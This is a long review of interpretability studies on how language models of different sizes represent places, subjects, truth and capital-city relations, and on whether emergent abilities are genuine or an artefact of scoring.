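A model must represent a place before it can apply a relation to that place. In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) studied how Mistral-7B represents places. They gave the model the names of 6,294 places in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in four north-eastern US states, each with its country, province or state. For each name, they recorded 4,096 numbers at each of three layers (early, middle and late) and plotted each number on a map at the place's location.

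They then used Moran's I to test whether nearby places had similar values. This measure is close to 0 when values are scattered at random and approaches 1 when similar values cluster. About 15% of the numbers (1,841 of 12,288) had a statistically significant Moran's I of at least 0.3. Some rose gradually from northern to southern Italy, although no prompt mentioned north or south. But the prompts named the province, so this pattern may come from the province names rather than the town names.

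Single numbers often mixed several patterns, such as high values for both New York State and Northern Ireland. To separate them, De Sabbata and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on the middle layer. Only 67 of these features, or 0.2%, had a clear geographical pattern. The percentage is this small because 99.53% of the features were never active for any place name. Of the roughly 150 that were active, more than 40% had a geographical pattern.

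One feature was active across southern Italy, and another for both north-eastern Italy and north-western England. A third was strongly active for big cities, including New York, Philadelphia, London, Manchester and Milan. This third feature is the most relevant here because it is evidence of a category for cities, or perhaps for large cities. It is not a feature for capitals, since most of these cities aren't capitals. The four US states offer a simple way to look for a feature for state capitals, which should be active for Albany, Trenton, Hartford and Harrisburg but not for New York or Philadelphia.

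### Readable information and used information

De Sabbata and colleagues did not intervene on the features they found, so their maps show what information is present but not how the model uses it. Probes have the same limit, because a probe might read "Warsaw" from the hidden state for "Poland" even if the model finds the capital by another route.

An intervention can show whether the model uses the information. If removing it changes the answer, the model was using it, provided the removal did not otherwise damage the hidden state. If replacing Texas with California in the hidden state changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the evidence is stronger, because general damage would be unlikely to produce that particular city.

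A model can also use information that researchers can't easily read. When Lv and colleagues converted the output of the crucial feed-forward block directly into word probabilities, both the country and the capital had a probability of zero. Yet adding that output to the hidden state made the capital more probable than the country. A researcher who looked only at the block's output would have missed its role in predicting the capital.

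However, a very strong push might produce "Sacramento" through a pathway that is inactive in an ordinary run. To guard against this, researchers can check that a moderate push has a proportionate effect and that removing the same information makes ordinary answers less accurate.

### Testing for a partly general relation

One successful swap shows that two places can share a mechanism. To find out how far a relation extends, researchers would first select countries whose capitals the model reliably names, since a swap may fail only because the model doesn't know a fact. With 150 such countries, they could apply the update from each one to the other 149, making 22,350 tests.

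| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Nearly every update works for nearly every country | One general relation |
| European updates work only for European countries, and African ones only for African countries | Several regional relations |
| Updates work for most countries but fail for some whose capitals the model knows | A general relation, with separate links for the exceptions |
| Each update works only for its own country | Separate links |

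An update for "largest city of" would pass most of these tests, so a further test should check that the capital-city update produces Canberra and not Sydney for Australia. Removing the shared part should also make the model worse at naming capitals without affecting its answers about currencies or languages. If the model still named half of the capitals, it would have another way to retrieve those capitals.

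The 21.3% that Merullo and colleagues report is compatible with a partly general relation, but it comes from one update and does not show whether the other cases failed because the model did not know the capital or because the update does not work for every country. Their prompts also named the country. A fuller test would apply the same update to a prompt that identifies Poland only by its anthem. If the update worked when the prompt named Poland but not when the model had to infer the country, the relation would be general across countries but not across descriptions of them, and the model would still fail many nested prompts.

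## How internal concepts differ between small and large models

Most evidence about a shared capital-of mechanism comes from studying one model at a time. To learn whether larger models contain concepts that smaller ones lack, researchers have to take the same measurement inside models of several sizes. The studies that do this mostly concern other concepts, such as school subjects or the truth of a statement, and their results differ on how much size matters.

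### School subjects in ten Pythia models

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, looked for nine categories, such as physics, law and history, in ten Pythia models. These were the eight sizes described earlier and two smaller ones, with 14 and 31 million parameters. They gave each model about 26,000 multiple-choice exam questions and recorded the hidden state at the end of each question.

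They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of the 12-billion-parameter model. It had 512 features, of which only one could be active for any question. They decided whether a category was present as follows:

1. For each feature, another language model read ten questions that strongly activated it and wrote a label, such as "Newton's Laws Applications".
2. That language model used the label to guess which of ten further questions activated the feature. The researchers kept the feature only if the guesses contained at most one mistake.
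3. They assigned the feature to a subject if its label was close enough in meaning to the subject's name.
4. For each Pythia model, they calculated what percentage of these features were active.

In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, less than 5% of the features were active. Between 160 and 410 million parameters, the share jumped by 93 percentage points to about 95%, and it stayed at 98% or more in most of the larger models. Over the same range, the shares for biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics each rose from 10% or less to at least 90%. Business was the exception. A few of its features were active even in the smallest models, but the results were not stable until models had more than 1 billion parameters. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to hold such categories, and that smaller models use their parameters for common surface patterns.

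The researchers also tracked the share of features that were active in the 12-billion-parameter model during training. It was below 3% in the first 1,000 steps, rose by 19 percentage points by step 5,000 (about 10 billion tokens), and rose by another 18 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 32 points, before rising by 56 between steps 30,000 and 40,000. By the end of training it was above 99%. Some features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active almost from the start, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business were inactive until about step 10,000.

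### An autoencoder made for the largest model

The jump at 410 million parameters would be striking if it showed when the categories first exist. But the researchers trained the autoencoder only on the largest model, whose hidden states contain 5,120 numbers. To apply it to the others, they rotated each smaller model's hidden states to match the largest model's as closely as possible:

smaller model's hidden states × rotation ≈ largest model's hidden states

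The fit between the smaller models' hidden states and the autoencoder was measured in two ways. A measure of overall structure was above 0.90 (where 1 is perfect) even for the smallest model. The other measure, which compared the angles between pairs of questions, was only 0.34 for the smallest model, rose sharply from 410 million parameters, and exceeded 0.95 from 2.8 billion. So the features became active at about the size where the hidden states began to fit the autoencoder well.

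The smallest models may lack the categories, which would explain why their hidden states fit badly. It is equally possible that they have the categories but arrange them differently, so an autoencoder made for another model cannot detect them. The jump is probably steeper because only one feature can be active per question. That feature must be the strongest of 512, so a modest mismatch might leave the same few features active on nearly every question.

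The results from training have a similar weakness, because the researchers applied an autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint to all the earlier ones. The model is unlikely to have lost about a third of its categories between steps 20,000 and 30,000 and then quickly regained them. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganising its features or training less effectively for a while. If it was reorganising them, the percentage partly measures how closely a checkpoint resembles the finished model.

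The labels are also loose. Only three features were assigned to history, and none is clearly about it. They were "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions". "Comparative Analysis" also counted towards mathematics, economics and philosophy.

A fairer test would train a separate probe on each model's hidden states and check whether the probe could tell unseen chemistry questions from unseen law questions. A 160-million-parameter model would probably pass, since the two subjects use such different words. The 410-million-parameter threshold therefore seems to be the size at which Pythia models begin to arrange these questions as the largest one does. That change may be due to depth rather than parameter count, because the 410-million-parameter model also has twice as many layers as the 160-million-parameter one.

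### True and false statements about cities

Vocabulary is enough to identify the subject of an exam question, but not to tell whether "The city of Baghdad is in China" is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used such statements to compare Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, asking whether each model represents truth in the same way for different subjects.

Besides the statements about cities, the datasets included Spanish translations ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which is false), comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), and versions with "not". The wrong countries in the false statements about cities were chosen in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that a probe could not succeed by learning that statements ending in "China" tend to be true.

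To find where a model might represent truth, they compared a prompt about Chicago being in Canada with one about Toronto being in Canada, and copied hidden states from one run into the other. In the 13-billion-parameter model, copying the hidden states at the end of the statement, including its full stop, changed whether the model called the statement true. They then calculated a direction from those hidden states:

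truth direction = average for true statements − average for false statements

A probe based on this direction classifies a new statement by how far the statement's hidden state lies along the direction. If the direction represents truth in general, a probe trained on statements about numbers should also work on statements about Spanish words.

It did so better in larger models. At 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified the Spanish translations more than 95% correctly, whichever of three training methods the researchers used. Probes for the 7-billion-parameter model transferred less well. Plots of the hidden states for the number comparisons suggest why:

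| Llama-2 model (parameters) | Main pattern in the hidden states for number comparisons |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | Statements group by surface features, such as containing the word "eighty" |
| 13 billion | True and false statements separate, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" |
| 70 billion | True and false statements separate in the same direction for both |

The pattern at 13 billion parameters is what one would expect if the model represented which number is bigger. When the first number is bigger, a "larger than" statement is true and a "smaller than" statement is false, so the two sets would separate in opposite directions. They can share a direction only if the model represents something that applies to both. Marks and Tegmark therefore conclude that larger models have a more abstract notion of truth, while smaller ones mainly represent surface features.

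A model that seems to represent truth might instead represent only how probable a text is. But when statements contain "not", the true ones tend to be less probable than the false ones, because "The city of Paris is not in" makes a model expect "France". Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some of these statements. A model might also represent close association, as between Beijing and China, which would again give the wrong answer after "not". There is evidence of something like this in the 13-billion-parameter model. In its early layers, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions depending on whether they contained "not", and the directions lined up only in later layers.

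### Does the model use the truth direction?

Marks and Tegmark also moved hidden states along the truth direction to see whether the models would call false statements true. They tested this on the Spanish translations, using directions found from other subjects. A score of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones.

| Statements used to find the direction | 13 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
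|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.66 |

The 70-billion-parameter model did much better than the 13-billion-parameter model only with the direction found from number comparisons. One possible reason is that statements about cities and translations both pair things that often appear together, such as Paris with France or "carne" with "meat", while number comparisons do not. The smaller model may have a concept that covers learned pairs, and the larger model may extend it to comparisons. The results do not include the 7-billion-parameter model, so they do not show whether it uses such a direction.

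*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes still worked across negation in six topics. Its results support the effect of size but also show that size is not the only cause.

| Model (parameters) | Topics in which the probe generalised |
|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion, trained to follow instructions | 6 of 6 |

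The newer 8-billion-parameter model matched the older 13-billion-parameter one, so differences in training can make up for a difference in size. Training to follow instructions also helped, without adding any parameters.

The choice of layer also affects comparisons between models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a probe that was almost perfect on simple factual statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, it labelled true statements with "not" as false and false ones as true. It classified both kinds of statement correctly only in the middle layers. Researchers who picked an early layer in a small model and a later one in a large model could mistake a difference between layers for a difference between model sizes.

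Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that none of these statements can be used to distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. Still, their result is the best evidence here that a concept becomes more general as models get larger. The models come from one family, the concept applies across unrelated subjects, and interventions show that it affects the answers of the two larger models.

### How a truth direction could form

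Language models are trained without labels for which statements are true, but Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that representing truth may help them predict text, because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, they found that two claims from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore predict text better if it assigns a higher probability to false statements after one has already appeared.

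They tested the idea with a one-layer transformer trained on sequences of four words, for example "France Paris Poland Warsaw". In a true sequence both answers are correct, and in a false one both are random. If a share ρ of the sequences is true and there are many possible answers, the average saving from knowing which kind of sequence this is comes to

saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

When half the sequences are true, the model saves one bit each time it predicts the second answer. When 99% are true, it saves only about 0.08 bits. The model still learned to separate true from false sequences at 99%, and even at 99.9%, though more slowly.

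The mechanism depends on stored facts. After "France Paris", the model compares Paris with the capital it has stored for France. If they match, parts of the hidden state cancel out, leaving it shorter. The model then rescales every hidden state to a standard length, which strengthens what is left, including the stored answer for Poland. It therefore predicts "Warsaw" after "Poland" with more confidence when the earlier statement is true than when it is false.

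The model has to memorise the facts before it can compare anything with them. In a version where all the parameters could change, it memorised them within 1,000 training steps, but a probe could not separate true from false until about step 7,500. The order was the same in small transformers trained on ordinary sentences, although each learned only one relation. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test whether the direction carries over from one relation to another, as it does in Llama-2, although that is the feature of Llama-2 that most needs explaining.

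The pattern is less clear in their check of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They placed true or false statements before a factual sentence and trained a probe to tell which kind the model had read. A probe score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
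| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Memory and truth improved together, without a long gap between them. Ravfogel and colleagues think this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They also found no sign that rescaling creates the truth direction in Pythia, so the mechanism in real models probably differs in detail.

The explanation suggests that size could matter indirectly, because larger models store more facts, and a model that has stored few has little to compare a statement with. In the one-layer model, small size by itself rarely kept the encoding from forming. The encoding formed with hidden states of every length the researchers tried except the shortest, 32 numbers. Even the smallest Pythia models have hidden states several times that long.

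### How often a country and its capital must appear together

If general concepts depend on stored facts, then how often the training text repeats those facts should matter too. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this with 24 relations, including capital-of. For each one they checked whether a single formula could take a model from subject to answer:

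hidden state for the capital ≈ W × hidden state for the country + b

W, a table of numbers, and b, a list of numbers, are the same for every country. The researchers estimated them from eight examples. Adding a fixed offset, as in Paris − France + Poland, is the special case in which W leaves the country unchanged. The more general formula can also handle official languages, because W can map both Argentina and Mexico to Spanish.

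They tested the formula by using it to calculate how to change one subject's hidden state so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "Warsaw" for France. They treated a relation as almost perfectly linear if this worked more than 90% of the time. Then they counted how often the subjects and answers appeared together in the training text.

On average, relations passed this test once their pairs had appeared together often enough:

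- about 1,000 times for an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters
- about 2,000 times for GPT-J, which has 6 billion
- about 4,000 times for an OLMo model with 1 billion

The larger OLMo model needed about a quarter as many appearances of the pairs in a relation as the smaller one for the relation to become linear. The timing of these appearances during training did not matter. If the pairs were common enough, the relation was usually linear by the first checkpoint examined, after 41 billion tokens.

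For example, if the pairs in some relation appear together once in every 500 million tokens and the thresholds hold, the 7-billion-parameter model would reach 1,000 appearances after 500 billion tokens, but the smaller one would not reach 4,000 until it had read 2 trillion. Anyone who compared the two after 1 trillion tokens would find the relation only in the larger model, although the smaller one would acquire it with more text.

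Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to establish an effect of size. GPT-J needed twice as many appearances as the larger OLMo model, though the two are almost the same size, so something besides size must affect the threshold. The figures are also averages over each relation. A model could pass because France and Japan appear very often with their capitals, even if Burkina Faso and Ouagadougou rarely appear together.

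A linear formula is also neither necessary nor sufficient for correct answers. Given five solved examples, the larger OLMo model named the correct constellation for 84% of stars, but the intervention worked for only 44%. Each star had appeared with its constellation only 21 times on average, so the model may have stored many of the pairs separately. In an earlier checkpoint, the intervention worked for 65% of countries and their foods, but the model answered only 42% correctly.

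Repetition helps a model memorise country-capital pairs, and it is also associated with having one formula that works for all of them. Memorisation and the formula may therefore develop together, and a small model could lack the formula mainly because it has not seen the pairs often enough. The study also included the relation between a country and its largest city, which shares most of its answers with the capital relation, but the researchers did not check whether the models distinguished the two.

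### The shape of the hidden states

Some researchers compare the overall arrangement of models' hidden states without looking for any particular concept. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) measured whether the distances between hidden states reflect the differences that matter for choosing the next word. If they did, the hidden states for two prompts that called for different words would be far apart. Xu compared the part of the hidden state that most affects next-token scores with random parts of the same size.

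In seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the middle layers were clearly organised for prediction. In the late layers, models with hidden states of up to 1,024 numbers gradually lost this organisation during training, even while their predictions improved, whereas models with hidden states of 2,048 or more numbers kept it throughout.

In Pythia, that puts the boundary between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, while Sawmya and colleagues found theirs between 160 and 410 million, so the 410-million-parameter model counts as small by the first method and large by the second. The number of layers cannot explain Xu's boundary, because the 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the 410-million-parameter one. The number of dimensions in the hidden state is a more plausible cause.

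The smaller models still contained the information, however. A few dominant directions in their hidden states had masked the useful arrangement, which reappeared when Xu removed those directions. This is another case in which a small model appeared to lack something because of how it was measured.

Xu has since rewritten the paper with a different argument. The abstract of the November 2026 version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, does not mention a difference between small and large models. Xu reports that certain changes to the last hidden state barely move the scores for the next token but strongly affect which token the model predicts. This held in all ten models tested, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Xu now warns that comparing hidden states by distance, which the earlier result relied on, can miss differences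 that matter.

A difference in geometry between two models is poor evidence that one has a concept the other lacks. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that common measures of geometry mainly reflect training choices, such as how much text the model processes in each training step, and that none of them reliably predicts performance. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances within a prompt resemble those on a branching tree. The number of parameters only weakly predicted this resemblance, and the effect of size changed direction from one subject to another.

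### Circuits that work alike at every size

The strongest evidence that small and large models don't differ much internally comes from circuits, which are small sets of a model's parts and connections that are enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the signals outside it with signals from a misleading prompt.

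The study used four tasks. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Given a war that began in 1732 and ended in "17__", it should fill in a number above 32. The third task required a verb that agreed with its subject, and the fourth required a pronoun that matched a person's name.

All the models except the smallest eventually performed about equally well, and they learned each task after training on similar amounts of text. The attention heads responsible also appeared at similar times. For example, heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size. More parameters did not always speed up learning. On the task about John and Mary, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at a speed closer to that of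 the 160-million-parameter model.

The steps in the computation were also similar. Attention heads sometimes stopped doing a job during training and others took it over, but the overall procedure stayed the same. Larger models used more parts to carry it out. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a different task, tracking items as they change places. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, a model's design and random starting parameters affected which method it learned much more than its size did.

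These results count against the idea that larger models generally work differently from small ones. They are much weaker evidence about concepts that small models may lack, because Tigges and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that small models can do. The tasks also don't require recalling facts from training, since the names and the year are in the prompt. A 160-million-parameter model could have these same circuits even if it had no general capital-of relation.

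The findings on circuits and truth directions are compatible if models of different sizes use similar procedures but apply them to different material. A small model and a large one might both copy a country to the final position and then convert it to a capital. The large model might do this for 190 countries and the small one for 60, because the large model has stored more facts and its relations become linear after fewer repetitions.

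### What models learn first

In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed GPT-2 small through training and compared how it treated whole classes of words with how it treated individual words. When the model learned a construction, it behaved correctly for the class before it did so for particular words. It learned different constructions abruptly, one after another.

They studied linguistic categories rather than facts, but the same order could hold for capitals. After "The capital of Peru is", a model might first learn to expect a place name and only later learn to expect "Lima". It would then learn the category before the pairs of countries and capitals, the reverse of what Ravfogel and colleagues found for truth. Both results can hold, because expecting a place name improves predictions even if the model knows no capitals, whereas judging whether a statement is true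 requires a stored fact to compare it with. Models therefore do not learn every concept by memorising first and generalising later.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to find features shared by several checkpoints and follow many of them at once. This avoids judging early checkpoints by features taken only from the last one. Most features began to form around one point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. The paper describes an early stage in which the model learns word statistics and a later one in which it learns features. This agrees with the earlier finding that simple word counts predict a model's output best near the start of training.

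These stages may be much the same in models of every size. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found the same sequence of three phases in the geometry of OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion.

### When a concept has the same direction everywhere

A probe trained on one subject can work on another only if the concept has a similar direction in both. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out when this happens in a simple network. To apply their idea to capitals, we can compare the direction from ordinary cities to capitals in Europe with the corresponding direction in Africa. If α is the cosine of the angle between them, it is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

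The answer depends on how far the concept varies with its context. Let ν be the strength of the differences that depend on the combination, such as being a capital in Africa in particular, divided by the strength of the difference between capitals and other cities everywhere. With one value for the network's inputs and another for the outputs it has to produce, α at the end of training is

α = (1 − √(ν_inputs × ν_outputs)) / (1 + √(ν_inputs × ν_outputs))

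α is 0.6 if both values are 0.25, and 1 if either is zero. A network therefore ends up with a fully shared direction when either its inputs or its required outputs represent the concept the same way in every context.

Yang and colleagues also derived how often a probe trained in one context fails in another:

error ≈ Φ(−s × α)

Here Φ gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a value, and s measures how well separated the two groups are in the new context. If s is 2, the probe is wrong about 2% of the time when α is 1 and about 12% of the time when α is 0.6. The probes for Llama-2 could have transferred better in larger models either because the directions were more alike or because true and false statements were further apart. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

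In this theory, adding layers makes a concept's directions more alike. The formula does not include the length of the hidden state, so widening a network would not have this effect by itself. The exact formula applies only to a network without a transformer's nonlinear steps, and only to two yes-or-no concepts in balanced data. The theory is still a reason to vary the number of layers separately from the number of parameters, which is not possible when comparing Llama-2 models.

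### From training order to model size

The frequency study gives some support to the idea that a small model is like a large one that stopped training early, because a smaller model apparently needs more repetitions to reach the same result. On this view, if the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model acquires a concept halfway through training, the 410-million-parameter model may never get that far.

Xu originally found, by contrast, that the smaller models had the organised late layers at first but lost them as training continued, while the larger models kept them. If that result holds up, more training would make the two groups less alike. The circuit study fits neither pattern, since models of very different sizes learned the same simple tasks after similar amounts of text.

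The order in which a single model learns things can suggest what a concept depends on. If a model never separates true from false statements before it has stored the relevant facts, then separating them probably requires those facts, and a small model that lacks them should fail for that reason. But Jian and Manning's result comes only from GPT-2 small, so it doesn't show whether a model ten times as large would learn the categories sooner, or learn categories that the small one never would.

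Researchers would have to follow the same concept through training at several model sizes, with a new probe for each model, to tell whether a small model is learning slowly or is limited by its size. For capitals, they could test the linear formula at every Pythia checkpoint, using countries whose capitals the model already names correctly. If the 410-million-parameter model were still improving at the last checkpoint, it might only need more text. If it had levelled off well below the 12-billion-parameter model on the same countries, its size would be the more likely explanation.

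## Whether concepts appear suddenly, and why larger models gain them

In the Llama 3 models, the compositionality gap shrank gradually with size, but in Pythia, features for school subjects went from almost absent to almost all active between 160 and 410 million parameters. The scoring method alone can produce such a contrast, so it is hard to tell from a graph whether a concept appeared suddenly.

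### The 2022 definition

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites results in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The series has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise could have been steep or gentle.

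The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 rose above chance on the MMLU exam questions at 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher at 280 billion and its Chinchilla at only 70 billion. The three models were trained with much closer amounts of computation, at 3 to 5 × 10²³ operations. Wei and colleagues therefore warn against treating the threshold as a fixed property of an ability and expect better training text to lower it.

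Another of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, later succeeded with 540 billion parameters. Chance-level scores up to one size are therefore weak evidence that larger models will also fail.

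### How multiplication makes gradual gains look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer has several tokens and the model must get all of them right, then roughly

probability of a correct answer ≈ (probability of a correct token)^(number of tokens)

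If every answer to the addition problems had three digits, and the model got each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. The 13-billion-parameter model would then get about twice as many digits right as the smallest model, even though its score for whole answers is almost as low.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking whole answers right or wrong. Even under the strict scoring, the smallest models scored above chance once the test included many more questions. Earlier tests had too few questions to detect such low success rates.

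The same arithmetic applies to nested prompts. Suppose a model recalls each fact with the same probability, independently of the others, and never fails to combine the facts it has recalled:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of recalling one fact | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Two-hop accuracy | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Three-hop accuracy | 0.027 | 0.216 | 0.729 |
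| Composability | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The large model's recall is three times the small model's, but its three-hop accuracy is 27 times as high. On a test with 50 three-hop questions, the small model would have about a one-in-four chance of scoring zero. In this example the small model combines facts perfectly and just recalls fewer of them, but a researcher who saw that score might conclude that it could not combine them.

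Composability removes this effect because it counts only prompts for which the model knows every separate fact. Out of 1,000 three-hop prompts, the small model knows all three facts for about 27, and the large model for about 729. Each answers all of those prompts correctly, so both have a composability of 100%. If composability rises with size, something other than the number of known facts must have improved.

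Real facts are not independent. A model that knows France's anthem almost certainly knows its capital too, so the small model's two-hop accuracy would be higher than 0.09 and the curve less steep. Composability also still involves some multiplication, because a model has to both find the bridge entity and use it, and because the answer may have several tokens, as "Ouagadougou" probably does.

### Jumps that finer scoring does not remove

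Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two scores, which measured either whether the answer matched exactly or whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability. The second score can jump even for a one-token answer. If the correct option's probability rises from 0.34 to 0.36 while another option stays at 0.35, the score goes from 0 to 1. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on some multiple-choice tasks. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks using the probabilities themselves, the jumps disappeared.

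This does not work for every task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark during training. Scores began to improve only once the pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. The turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answer. They therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. Under their definition, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

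That definition lets researchers compare a small model trained on a lot of text with a large one trained on less. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and two models with the same average may be good at different things. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in an emergent ability.

Averaging over questions can also mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends scoring easy and hard questions separately, varying the prompt, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. For capitals, separate scoring would mean one curve for countries like France and another for countries like Burkina Faso.

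### Making weak abilities reliable

nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, argues that scaling mostly makes models more reliable at things that small models already do some of the time. On this view, a model goes from seeming to understand something 10% of the time to 11%, and so on, without ever suddenly getting it. The post is an unfinished draft, and nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed all of it when publishing it.

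Nostalgebraist's argument draws partly on BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. On most of the tasks compared, BERT-Large with further training on the task did about as well as GPT-3 with solved examples in its prompt. Nostalgebraist took this as a sign that the small model already had much of the ability and that prompting is a poor way to find it. To succeed from a prompt, a model must work out what the task is and also be able to do it. In translation experiments described in the post, models given no examples often failed because they didn't attempt a translation.

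If this reading is right, a small model that answers an anthem prompt incorrectly should still give the correct capital a higher probability after that prompt than after one about another country's anthem. The Llama-2 results are consistent with this, since the 7-billion-parameter model already showed signs of finding and using the bridge entity. The reading would be doubtful if small models gave the correct capital no extra probability, even after further training on similar prompts, and larger models did. Nostalgebraist also added a note to the post about preliminary BIG-Bench results, in which two tasks showed a sudden change at around 100 billion parameters.

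In a comment on nostalgebraist's post, a researcher called janus pointed out that gradual gains can still produce sudden competence. If a task takes 100 tokens and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets 90% of tokens right succeeds about 0.003% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. Someone who wants the task done would see a real difference between these models, even though accuracy per token rose only slightly.

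Nostalgebraist replied that this matters only while the success rate per step passes through that range. He also suggested that accuracy on arithmetic might jump because a model does arithmetic in steps across its layers. Accuracy on nested prompts could jump for the same reason, since their two steps also have to happen in order.

### Chance in training

A number called the random seed determines a model's starting parameters and usually the order of its training text. Most comparisons of model sizes use one training run per size, so they cannot show how much a result depends on the seed.

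In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two groups still appeared when the researchers used a continuous score.

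Suppose the chance that a training run learns an ability is 20% in a small model, 50% in a medium one and 90% in a large one. The average over many runs would rise steadily with size, even though each run either learns the ability or doesn't. A researcher who trains one model of each size would have a 10% chance of seeing the small model succeed and the medium one fail, which would make the extra size look harmful.

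With eight attention heads per layer, models still needed at least three layers for any run to succeed, and considerably more for most runs to succeed. The smallest successful model in a published series may therefore be much larger than the smallest model that could have learned the task.

Zhao and colleagues found similar grouping in Qwen2.5 models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored in the upper range, but so did all the smaller copies when the share of exam questions rose above 20%. Much of what the copies had to relearn was how to answer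 in multiple-choice format, so this is better evidence about a skill than about a concept.

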